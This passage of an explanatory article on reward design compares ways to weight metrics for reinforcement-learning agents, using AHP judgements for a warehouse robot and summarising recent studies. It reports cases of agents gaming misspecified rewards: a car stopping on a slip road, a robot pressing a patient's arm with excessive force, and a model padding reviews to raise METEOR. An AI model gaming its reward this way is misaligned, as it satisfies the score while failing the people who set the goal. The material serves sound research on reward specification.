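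Switching points also depend on the surroundings, so weights that work in one building may fail in another. In Booth and colleagues' eating-and-drinking grid, 83% of experts wrote a reward that led to the right policy when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One expert's reward gave the agent 0.5 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay hungry.

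The robot has the same problem. If longer aisles halved both delivery rates, to 45 and 25 parcels an hour, B would win by 0.007 under the intended weights. The designer may want this, since A would deliver only 20 more parcels an hour than B instead of 40, but it is worth checking before moving the robot to a new site.

### Wrong weights, missing metrics and wrong measurements

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the term misweighting for a reward that contains the right metrics but gets their relative importance wrong. The reversed T/M is an example. They distinguish misweighting from measuring the right concept in the wrong way, such as using average traffic speed as a proxy for commuting time, and from errors of scope, in which the measurement covers too small an area or period. For example, a city that measures congestion only on its main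 roads may push traffic into side streets.

The warehouse robot's reward could have any of these errors even if the weights were perfect. If throughput counts a parcel when the robot picks it up, the robot can pick up and put down the same parcel all day. If the safety sensors cover only the main aisles, the robot can race through the others. If no metric covers damage, the robot gets the same reward for throwing a parcel as for placing it. Changing the weights would not fix these errors, and a higher weight on throughput would increase the reward for repeatedly picking up the same parcel.

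Leaving a metric out has the same effect as giving it a weight of 0. The consistency ratio can't show this, because the comparison matrix has no row for a metric nobody thought of. It also can't show that a metric measures the wrong thing, since the designer's answers may be perfectly consistent about what the metric was supposed to measure. It can help only with misweighting, and only when the wrong judgement contradicts others.

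Knox and colleagues describe a further error, in which two metrics partly measure the same outcome. A driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Such overlap can distort AHP weights even when every judgement is sincere. The robot's energy score already rewards some smoothness, because abrupt starts use extra charge. If the designer thought of gentle driving as a whole when judging smoothness, smoothness gets more influence than its weight of 0.067 suggests. Knox and colleagues recommend making the overlap a separate metric or removing it from all but one of the metrics that contain it.

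### What happened as agents became more capable

Pan and colleagues built nine wrong rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a wrong reward and then scored it with the right one. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

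| Task | Error in the reward | Kind of error | Did larger agents do worse by the right reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | Wrong measurement | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
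| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Missing metric | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong measurement | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk instead of cost | Wrong measurement | Yes, gradually |

(Pan and colleagues do not treat missing metrics as a separate kind of error, and group them with wrong measurements.)

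The clearest case is the traffic reward based on speed. With small networks, the self-driving car on the slip road merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, but with larger ones it stopped on the slip road. The many cars on the main road no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the average commute also got longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck. In most of the tasks, the wrong reward was positively correlated with the right one, so a reward can track good behaviour on ordinary runs and still cause a more capable agent to behave badly.

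Misweighting did harm in one case out of four, compared with four out of five for the other errors. The researchers constructed all nine cases themselves, so these counts don't show how common each kind of harm is, and two further results suggest that the count for misweighting is too low. In Riverraid, longer training on the misweighted reward first improved and then reduced performance as measured by the correct reward. To test whether software can spot bad policies, one of the researchers also labelled trained agents as acceptable or problematic. Of the agents with clear labels, 7 out of 10 from one traffic misweighting and 9 out of 12 from the other were problematic.

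The warehouse robot example shows why a better learner can reveal an existing mistake in the weights. Suppose policies A and B both score 0.9 for safety. A parked robot scores 1 for safety, energy and smoothness, but 0 for throughput.

| | Intended weights | T/M reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Policy B | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Parked | 0.733 | 0.857 |

The slip has reversed the whole ranking. An agent that has discovered only fast driving will stay with A, and nobody will notice that its weights are wrong. If it learns to drive gently, it will switch to B, and if it then tries standing still, it will stay parked and do no work. Adding the parked robot also narrows the margin for error, because A stops being the best of the three once T/M falls below about 1.6, well before B overtakes A.

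### What studies since 2025 have found

The agents in Pan and colleagues' experiments were small by current standards, and people wrote the rewards. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined methods in which language models write and revise the rewards, and found that high scores still did not guarantee the intended behaviour. On a set of humanoid robot tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two of the researchers rated recordings of the agents and judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written controller that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

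Two raters from the research team are a small sample, but hardly anyone would disagree about the patient's arm. The fault lies mostly in what these benchmark rewards measure, so it would not be reliably fixed by adjusting coefficients, which is mainly what the later rounds of these methods do. The researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between score and intended behaviour, but they did not compare weaker and stronger models to test this.

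Recent evidence on weights is mixed, but sometimes large changes have very little effect. In *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026), an agent controls the flow of a heated fluid, and two small penalties encourage smooth control. Varying either penalty's weight over a hundredfold range moved the main result, a measure of heat transfer, between 1.85 and 1.91. Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training, moved it between 1.83 and 2.11. These penalties were meant to have little effect on the main goal, so the result is weaker evidence about metrics that compete directly.

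A stable average can also hide a change in one metric. *ProSR* (2026) trains a model to reason about the positions of objects in images. Halving or doubling either of two penalty weights lowered the model's average score by less than one point out of 69. But halving one of the weights raised a measure of faulty reasoning about elevenfold, from 0.0017 to 0.0186.

In other cases, giving a metric more weight lowered its score. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* gave correct syntax 60% of the reward, and the syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 without the extra emphasis. The model had settled into a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. In simulations of human arm movements, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that a lower penalty for effort did not reliably make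 movements faster. With very low penalties, one agent sometimes struggled to press a button correctly.

Such failures arise when training does not find the best policy for the given weights, so better importance judgements cannot prevent them. Booth and colleagues had already found that results depend strongly on the learning algorithm. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for their grid and ranked the rewards by how well the agents ate. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one. When they compared four algorithms using 107 rewards, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

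*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), a study of steering an already trained robot towards a user's preferences, reports the same dependence. A weight of 1 worked best with a step size of 8, but success fell to 55.6% with a step size of 32, where a weight of 0.1 held up better. If a designer changes AHP weights to suit such a setting, the weights no longer express what the designer thinks is important. Knox and colleagues advise leaving the reward alone in this situation and putting any help for the learner into separate terms.

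### Changing one judgement at a time

Before deployment, the designer can test whether the choice of policy depends on a doubtful judgement. The designer moves each judgement one step up and one step down the scale, recomputing the weights each time and checking which policy scores highest. The robot's six judgements give twelve variants. For example, S/T changes from 2 to 1 in one variant and from 2 to 3 in another.

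A stays ahead of both B and the parked robot in all twelve cases. Its smallest leads are 0.025 over B and 0.007 over the parked robot. Both occur when T/E falls from 2 to 1, so that judgement is worth rechecking.

This test takes very little work, because the designer has already measured how each policy scores on each metric and only has to add the scores up again. However, it can't detect the original slip. If the designer starts from the matrix with T/M reversed, the parked robot wins all twelve times and B beats A every time, because a single step is too small to undo the mistake. The test also covers only the policies on the list. Without the parked robot, the designer would have thought A was safer than it is.

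Retraining the agent for each variant can reveal policies that nobody thought of, but it takes much more computation. Twelve variants with five random seeds each need 60 training runs. Using one seed would reduce this to 12, but the fluid-control results show that the seed can matter more than the weight.

Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, tried a quick way to test the five reward weights for a simulated satellite that divides its bandwidth among 19 areas. Li raised and lowered each weight by 20%, training for 50,000 steps each time. That is a tenth of a full run, so testing all five weights took as many steps as training one agent fully. Raising the penalty for switching by 20% increased the data rate by 157 megabits per second under one unfamiliar traffic pattern and by 130 under another. Experts had given that penalty far less weight than these results suggested.

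A short run may show only that the agent learns faster at first. These two figures are also the largest gains from three rounds of tests. Li also used the test results to set weights that changed with the traffic, and that agent averaged 103 megabits per second. An agent with nearly constant weights, which nobody had tuned for the new conditions, reached 342. Li attributes the difference to the reward changing during training, which kept disrupting the agent's estimates of future reward. It would be sensible to use short runs to find the weights that need attention and full runs to decide what to do about them.

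Nyanhongo and colleagues describe EPIC, a measure that compares two rewards without training an agent. It removes differences of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), then calculates how closely the rewards correlate and expresses the result as a distance between 0 and 1. EPIC needs rewards for most of the possible moves between situations, but their proposed variant copes better with incomplete data. Two rewards separated by a small distance can still lead to different behaviour. For example, the rewards for T/M = 1 and T/M = 1/2 are very similar, but A beats B under one and loses to it under the other.

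### Looking at what each metric contributes

A single total hides the reason why one policy wins. The designer can recover it by recording each weighted score separately. A's lead over B then breaks down as follows:

| | Intended weights | T/M reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | +0.107 | +0.057 |
| Energy | −0.027 | −0.029 |
| Smoothness | −0.033 | −0.071 |
| A's lead | +0.047 | −0.043 |

In the right-hand column, smoothness influences the result more than throughput does, even though the designer judged smoothness the least important metric. This mismatch should prompt the designer to review the questionnaire. For a weighted sum, checking each metric's influence needs no extra training and only a few more columns in the log.

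Iucci (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, applied a more elaborate version, called reward decomposition, to a simulated warehouse robot at Ericsson. The robot's program chose how much to slow down or speed up near people and obstacles. It received separate rewards for obstacles, speed, progress towards the goal, direction and collisions, and learned a separate estimate for each. An earlier version had been overcautious and slowed down constantly. Iucci plotted the distribution of each reward and checked that all except the collision penalty lay roughly between −150 and 200, so that none outweighed the others. The collision penalty was deliberately set at −5,000.

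The program can also use the decomposition to explain a choice briefly, by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Under the intended weights, throughput alone explains choosing A over B, because its advantage of 0.107 is greater than the combined disadvantages of 0.027 and 0.033. Under the faulty weights, smoothness alone explains choosing B over A, because its advantage of 0.071 is greater than the disadvantage of 0.057. A designer who reads that the robot drives gently "because of smoothness" can object without understanding eigenvectors.

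Iucci credits decomposition with helping to refine the reward, and the later robot chose from a wider range of speeds. But the thesis did not test how much of the improvement came from decomposition. It also compared actions by their reward at a single step, although the robot was learning to maximise its return. After training, the robot picked the action with the highest immediate reward 44% of the time, and the other 56% of its choices may have been mistakes or good planning. Comparing actions by contributions to the return is more informative than comparing them by immediate reward.

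The range of a metric's rewards can also mislead, because only differences between policies affect the choice between them. The table above therefore compares two policies instead of giving each metric's share of one total.

Automated reward design now uses the same information. Of the 12 methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists as using feedback from trained agents or recordings, eight provide statistics on the separate parts of the reward to the language model. The model can then detect, for instance, that the value of one part never changes during training.

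### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

The remaining check asks people to rank recorded runs and compares their order with the order of the returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

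Their example is a car whose reward is 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs, and the reward's ranking differs from most people's on one of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Any crash penalty above 90 would put all six pairs in the right order.

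Suppose the designer watches A, B and the parked robot and ranks them in that order. The intended weights produce the same ranking, so all three pairs match and the coefficient is 1. The weights from the reversed judgement put every pair in the opposite order, which gives −1. The coefficient would still be −1 if perfectly consistent answers had produced the same bad weights.

This check has better experimental support than the other two. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the eating-and-drinking grid. The practitioners chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking of runs came from the task's true score, so it was more reliable than a person's ranking would be. In the later Lunar Lander study, where a person did choose between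 the recordings, Muslimani and colleagues again found better results with the coefficient, and participants reported a workload about 30% lower. Both studies were small, and participants used the coefficient to choose or tune a reward, not to check AHP weights.

The main drawback is the time people spend comparing runs. In the grid, coefficients based on 12 runs agreed closely with those based on 1,200, but a more complex task may need more than 12. Comparing 12 runs pair by pair takes up to 66 judgements, while the robot's matrix takes six. For Lunar Lander, the expert reviewed 148 pairs of recordings. But once the runs are ranked, the designer can test any number of weightings against the ranking without training another agent.

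The recordings have to cover very different behaviour. If every run resembles policy A, the coefficient can't show that the reward is higher for a parked robot. Muslimani and colleagues got variety by recording partly trained agents with different rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that it could also come from taking a run with undesirable behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and checking that the return goes up.

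A ranking of runs can also reveal errors other than wrong weights. If no set of weights brings the coefficient close to 1, the reward is probably missing a metric or measuring one wrongly, unless the people's rankings are unreliable.

The weights can be wrong when the recordings do not show what matters. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple jobs such as pressing a button, but only at 0.36 for helping patients. Success in helping patients depends partly on forces that video does not show. For the warehouse robot, it would help to show people the measured distances and braking forces next to each recording.

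## When do other ways of setting the weights work better?

A designer who doesn't want to compare the metrics in pairs can give every metric the same weight, or base each weight only on the metric's rank. A program can also fit the weights to people's choices between recorded runs, train several policies for people to choose from, or adjust the weights during training. Some of these methods need no answers from people, and others need thousands.

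### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. The correlation was 0.48 for an equally weighted sum of predictors such as grades and test scores, and 0.38 for regression weights tested on students outside the sample used to fit them. A regression on a small sample fits chance patterns in that sample, and equal weights avoid this.

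Equal weights also do well because different weighted sums often rank things in much the same way. Suppose the warehouse robot's four metrics vary equally across policies, and every pair of metrics has the same correlation ρ. The correlation between the reward with the intended weights and the reward with equal weights is then

√((0.25(1 − ρ) + ρ)/(0.378(1 − ρ) + ρ))

where 0.25 and 0.378 are the sums of the squared weights. With ρ = 0.5 the result is 0.95, so the choice of weights hardly matters. With ρ = 0 it is 0.81, and with ρ = −0.2 it is 0.63.

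Dawes's predictors mostly rose together, since students with good grades tend to have good test scores, but a reward designer's metrics often don't. Once an agent has made all the improvements that don't worsen another metric, it can deliver more parcels only by using more energy or turning more sharply, so the metrics are negatively correlated among the best policies. Equal weights rank the parked robot first, the gentle policy B second and the fast policy A last, which is the reverse of the intended order.

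Recent experiments still show that equal weights can be hard to improve on. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on responses that another model had scored against a list of criteria. In one version all criteria counted equally, and in another GPT-4o predicted how much each should count. With GPT-4o's weights, the average score over six benchmarks was 0.2 points lower than with equal weights for one model, and 0.6 and 0.9 points higher for the other two.

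In *GDB-Reward*, Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompts for an image generator, so that the images would match a graphic design specification. The reward combines nine scores in three groups: how the image looks, whether its text and colours are right, and whether it has the right number of elements. By default, each group gets a third of the weight. When the researchers instead gave 90% of the weight to the last two groups, the overall score fell from 0.530 to 0.508.

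That overall score uses the default weights, which could favour the model trained with them. But that model also scores higher when the skewed weights are applied to the published scores, by 0.558 to 0.525. Training with the skewed weights should have produced the better model under those weights, so the result suggests a training problem or chance. Each model was trained only once, apparently on just 50 of the 911 training designs.

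The formula Deganutti and colleagues give for their algorithm, GRPO, rescales the total reward, so a metric with twice the weight still has twice the influence on which image scores higher. This doesn't support their conclusion that hand-tuned weights are largely redundant because GRPO already rescales each metric. Their default weighting also depends on a judgement of importance. It gives the five appearance scores a third of the weight, whereas counting all nine scores equally would give them 56%.

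### Ranking the metrics

A ranking takes less effort than a set of ratios, and a formula can turn it into weights. With K metrics, the rank-exponent rule gives the metric in position k a weight proportional to

(K + 1 − k)^z

With z = 0, all weights are equal. With z = 1, the robot's metrics get weights in the ratio 4:3:2:1, and with z = 2, the ratio is 16:9:4:1. The table shows the three policies' scores.

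| | Safety | Throughput | Energy | Smoothness | Policy A | Policy B | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (z = 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Ranks, z = 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.740 | 0.710 | 0.700 |
| Ranks, z = 2 | 0.533 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.813 | 0.737 | 0.700 |
| AHP, intended | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.733 |

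Both sets of rank weights put the policies in the intended order, and those with z = 2 are very close to the AHP weights. This is partly luck, because safety would get 1.8 times the weight of throughput whether the designer thought it slightly more important or nine times as important. The designer also has to choose z, which means judging how much the top metrics should dominate.

In *I²C-GRPO*, Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on an agent that investigates network security alerts by asking questions, such as which computers contacted a suspicious one. Strong language models proposed questions for each point in a set of recorded investigations. Another model listed the findings those questions targeted, and a panel of three models ranked the findings by importance. During training, the agent earned the weights of the findings its own question targeted.

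The researchers then used F1 to measure how well the agents told attacks from harmless alerts. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if an agent catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. On all five test sets, F1 was higher with z = 1 than with equal weights, and higher still with z = 2. The gain from equal weights to z = 2 was between 3 and 6 percentage points, averaged over three training runs. Scores were still rising at z = 2, and Zloof and colleagues did not try a higher value.

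The order of the findings also mattered. On the hardest test set, the agent scored 0.731 with the panel's order, 0.675 with equal weights and 0.664 when a program shuffled the order before applying z = 2. Unequal weights therefore helped only when they favoured the right findings, and equal weights were safer than a random order.

Ranking suits this task better than pairwise comparison would, because comparing ten findings in pairs takes 45 comparisons. Repeating that at all 1,536 points in the training data would take about 69,000. But a single ranking contains no contradictions that could reveal a mistake. When one of the panel's models ranked the same lists 20 times, its rankings of each list had an average agreement of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Zloof and colleagues did not measure how well the three models agreed with each other.

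### Fitting weights to choices

People can also choose between recorded runs, leaving a program to find the weights that best explain their choices. Most such programs use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that people usually choose the run with the higher reward, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger:

P(run 1 preferred to run 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

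If the reward is a weighted sum with coefficients β₁ to βₙ, this becomes

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ

where d_i is how much higher run 1 scores on metric i. Finding the coefficients is then an ordinary logistic regression.

For example, suppose run 1 scores 0.2 higher than run 2 on safety and 0.3 lower on throughput, and people choose run 1 in 75% of their answers. The logarithm of 0.75/0.25 is 1.1. Run 3 scores only 0.1 higher than run 4 on safety and again 0.3 lower on throughput, and people choose it 25% of the time. This gives two equations:

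0.2β_S − 0.3β_T = 1.1
0.1β_S − 0.3β_T = −1.1

The solution is β_S = 22 and β_T = 11. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which matches the judgement S/T = 2. If people had chosen less reliably, with 60% and 40% instead of 75% and 25%, both coefficients would be smaller but the weights would be the same. With more pairs than metrics, no coefficients fit every percentage exactly, so the program finds those that make the recorded answers most probable.

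The method needs some disagreement among the people answering, because if everyone had chosen runs 1 and 4, we would know only that the ratio lies between 1.5 and 3.

Fitted weights have a clear advantage over importance judgements when a metric's range changes. If the designer triples the throughput range, the fitted coefficient triples too, but people who judge importance directly adjust their weights far too little.

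### What the fitted weights rewarded

*REMOR* shows how fitted weights can go wrong. Its reward for peer reviews has nine metrics. Eight are based on the share of sentences that do something useful, such as criticising the work or suggesting a solution. The ninth, METEOR, measures how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's. The researchers fitted the weights to 130 votes on which of two reviews was better overall.

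The plain Bradley–Terry fit gave negative weights to metrics including criticism, examples and praise. The researchers thought this made no sense and required all weights to be positive, overruling the votes with their own judgement of what a good review contains. The version that predicted votes best gave METEOR 8.67 of the 9 available points. Criticism got 0.01, and only because the researchers had set a minimum so that no metric would disappear.

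Part of METEOR's very large weight only offsets its low scores, since human reviews average 0.026 on METEOR and 0.212 on criticism. Even so, METEOR supplies about 79% of an average human review's reward and about 90% of the reward the model gained from reinforcement learning with these weights.

The resulting reviews were long and repetitive. The researchers judged them worse than those of a second model, trained with equal weights, and blamed the emphasis on METEOR. A review that repeats more of the paper scores higher on METEOR. This may not have been obvious from the votes, because the reviews people compared had not been written to maximise overlap. No independent readers compared the two models blind, and each model scored higher than the other on the reward it was trained with.

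This is weak evidence against fitting in general, because 130 votes are very few for nine weights. But like the weights that Bang and colleagues computed for software reviews, these weights measure how much each metric helps with prediction, not how important it is. Criticism got about a thousandth of the weight, and someone asked how much it matters in a peer review would be very unlikely to rate it that low.

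### Contradictory answers as noise

If someone's choices between three runs form a cycle, the Bradley–Terry model treats the contradiction as random variation and moves the three rewards closer together, so nobody has to answer again. With the AHP, the designer has to return to the questionnaire to resolve such a contradiction.

Each approach suits the amount of data it is usually used with. Suppose each pair in the example above got 100 answers and one person pressed the wrong button, reducing the 75% to 74%. The ratio of safety to throughput would change from 2 to 1.98, which is too small a difference to spend time on. But the robot's designer gave only six judgements, and one reversed answer nearly halved the weight of throughput.

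Averaging works only if the errors are random. People may contradict themselves because the recordings differ in something that the reward doesn't measure, or because safety matters more to them when a child is in view. More answers of the same kind would not fix this, but asking the person for a reason might. A program can list the answers that are least likely under the fitted weights, and the designer can ask about those.

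### Keeping the objectives separate

When people want different things, a single set of weights may satisfy none of them. In *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), each "teacher" compares pairs of short clips, and the program learns a separate reward model from each teacher's answers. It then trains several policies, each with a different balance between the teachers. The program doesn't learn how much each teacher should count. The people involved decide that by choosing a policy, which they can do after seeing what each one does.

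In four simulated control tasks, these policies came closer than five alternatives to what the teachers wanted. When a program pooled the conflicting answers into one reward model, the agent made no progress. But the measure favours a set of policies, because it scores each teacher by the best result from any policy in the set, so different policies can satisfy different teachers. If a warehouse needs one policy for all its robots, its operators would still have to compromise.

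The method also needs many answers. Most of the experiments used simulated teachers, with 3,900 comparisons each in the standard setting, though even 260 gave adequate results in one task. Performance held up reasonably well when a program reversed as many as 15% of the answers. In a small trial with real people, two of the researchers acted as teachers, one told to prefer fast running and the other calm movement. Each compared 200 pairs of clips in under 30 minutes, or about nine seconds per answer, so the number of questions evidently overstates the effort.

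Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, also let people answer that two runs are incomparable. Researchers often discard a pair when the person can't decide. Drago and colleagues argue that indecision is rational when one run is safer and the other faster, and that it shows where the objectives conflict.

Their model extends Bradley–Terry to four answers. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If δ₁ to δ_d are the differences between the runs on d objectives, the scores are:

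| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Run 1 is better | (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Run 2 is better | −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2 |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ√d × (standard deviation of the differences) + β |

The constants α, β and γ describe the person. Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, and there are two objectives. If run 1 is better by 3 on both, the person prefers it with a probability of 84%. If it is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the person calls the runs "incomparable" with a probability of 94%.

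With two objectives, a program with enough of these answers can recover both, though not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives explain the answers equally well, because the model uses only the total and the spread of the differences. For example, a gain of 2 on one objective with losses of 1 on two others gives the same probabilities as a gain of 1.73 on one, a loss of 1.73 on another and no change in the third. But a program can always recover the policy that is best for the equally weighted sum. The work is mostly theory, with one small grid world as an illustration.

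The robot's designer already knows what the four metrics are and can measure them, so there is no need to learn them from choices. But the AHP could include the extra answer, "I can't compare these." On Saaty's scale, a designer who can't say whether safety or throughput matters more can only enter 1, which means that they matter equally. A designer who could give the extra answer instead would then have a good reason to set a limit on one metric or to look at some policies before deciding.

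### Weights that change during training

An agent may learn one metric in a few steps and another only slowly. Several recent methods therefore move weight towards the metrics the agent is still learning.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. One of their two methods starts from equal weights and assumes no human preferences. At each step, the program calculates the gradient for each metric, which is the change to the model that would raise that metric fastest. It then updates the weights by

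new w_i ∝ w_i × e^(cI_i)

where c sets the speed and I_i measures how far the gradient for metric i points the same way as the sum of all the gradients. A metric gains weight if improving it also improves the others, or if its own gradient is large.

With GRPO, this model solved 83.6% of the problems using an average of 650 tokens. The best of three fixed weightings solved equally many but used 831. The weight for brevity fell from a third to about a fifth, with most of the difference going to correctness. It fell because the model learned brevity faster, not because anyone had decided that brevity mattered less.

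This did no harm because the metrics hardly conflicted. Among the fixed weightings, halving the weight for correctness from 0.5 to 0.25 changed the share of solved problems by only 0.1 percentage points. In two other models, shorter answers were less accurate, and Lu and colleagues report only limited gains there. The method therefore seems to help least when the metrics conflict, which is when a designer's priorities matter most.

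Lu and colleagues' other method keeps human weights but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the model has just reached a new best trade-off. Since the factor is the same for every metric, the ratios between the weights don't change. With standard GRPO, the factor should have no effect, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Yet they report a rise from 83.2% to 85.0% of problems solved in one GRPO comparison. If they used standard GRPO, this suggests that chance alone can produce a difference that large.

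*SAW* bases each metric's weight on the standard deviation of its rewards divided by their average, so a metric on which all recent responses score about the same gets little weight. In tests with two metrics, this gave small improvements over equal weights, such as a score of 18.8 instead of 18.2 out of 20 for summaries. It added less than 3% to the training time, while a version of Lu and colleagues' gradient method added about 160% to 190%.

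A designer can multiply these changing weights by fixed priorities, which *SAW* presents as a way to keep control, but the designer's judgement then only partly determines the final ratio between the weights. Suppose the robot's designer judges throughput twice as important as energy (T/E = 2), and the changing weights are 0.1 for throughput and 0.4 for energy. The agent then trains on a ratio of 2 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.5, so energy counts twice as much as throughput.

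Focal Reward is easier to reconcile with a designer's priorities. It multiplies each criterion's base weight by roughly (1 − P)², where P measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the better recent responses meet that criterion. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the better of its two versions beat every fixed weighting on all six benchmarks with all three models, by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average.

This is close to training on a fixed reward with diminishing returns, in which the penalty for each metric is its weight times the cube of its shortfall from a perfect score. A designer might well endorse that, since the first improvements to a very jerky robot are worth more than the last. But this reward differs from the weighted sum, and with the robot's intended weights, the penalty is 0.043 for policy B and 0.052 for policy A, so B now ranks higher. A designer who wants diminishing returns should specify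 them when defining the scores, then judge each metric's importance with those scores in mind.

Changing the weights during training can therefore help a policy learn, as long as the designer judges the finished policy by fixed weights. If two policies do equally well by the fixed weights, it doesn't matter that one was trained with changing weights. Changing the weights can also disrupt learning, as it seems to have done for Li's satellite.

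### When importance judgements are the better choice

Importance judgements have their clearest advantage before an agent exists. Fitting weights to people's choices between recorded runs requires recordings that include the trade-offs that matter. For the warehouse robot, people would have to see runs in which it nearly hits someone. The designer can judge the importance of safety relative to throughput without staging these near misses.

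People can also challenge the judgements. A safety officer who reads "S/T = 2" can object that it should be 5, and the designer can recompute the weights in seconds. *REMOR* also publishes its weights, but nobody stated that criticism is worth a thousandth of the total, so there is no stated judgement to dispute. The only way to change the result is to collect more votes or override them.

To adapt the weights to a new task, the designer only has to revise the pairwise judgements. If no one is in the warehouse at night, for example, the designer can change the three judgements about safety and keep the others. With fitted weights, people would have to compare runs again with the night shift in mind. In both cases the agent may need retraining, unless the designer already has a set of policies to choose from, as with LEMUR.

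| Method | What people provide | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A list of metrics | The metrics rise and fall together, or nobody can defend unequal weights |
| Rank-based weights | An ordered list | The order is clear but the ratios are not, or the list is long and changes often |
| Weights fitted to choices | Hundreds of choices between runs | People recognise good behaviour but can't explain it, and varied recordings exist |
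| Several policies | Hundreds or thousands of choices, then a decision | People disagree and can wait to see the options |
| Changing weights | Nothing, or base weights | The agent learns metrics at different speeds and they barely conflict |
| AHP | Six judgements for four metrics | There are few metrics, no recordings yet, and someone must justify the weights |

These recommendations rest mostly on how the methods work, because none of the studies above compares AHP weights with an alternative. Rank-based weights would be the easiest alternative to test, since a completed AHP matrix already gives the order of the metrics. For the robot, the rank-based weights for z = 2 differ from the AHP weights by a total of 0.07, less than the 0.10 needed to put B ahead of A. If agents trained with the two sets of weights usually behaved alike on other tasks too, designers could rank their metrics without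 judging ratios.
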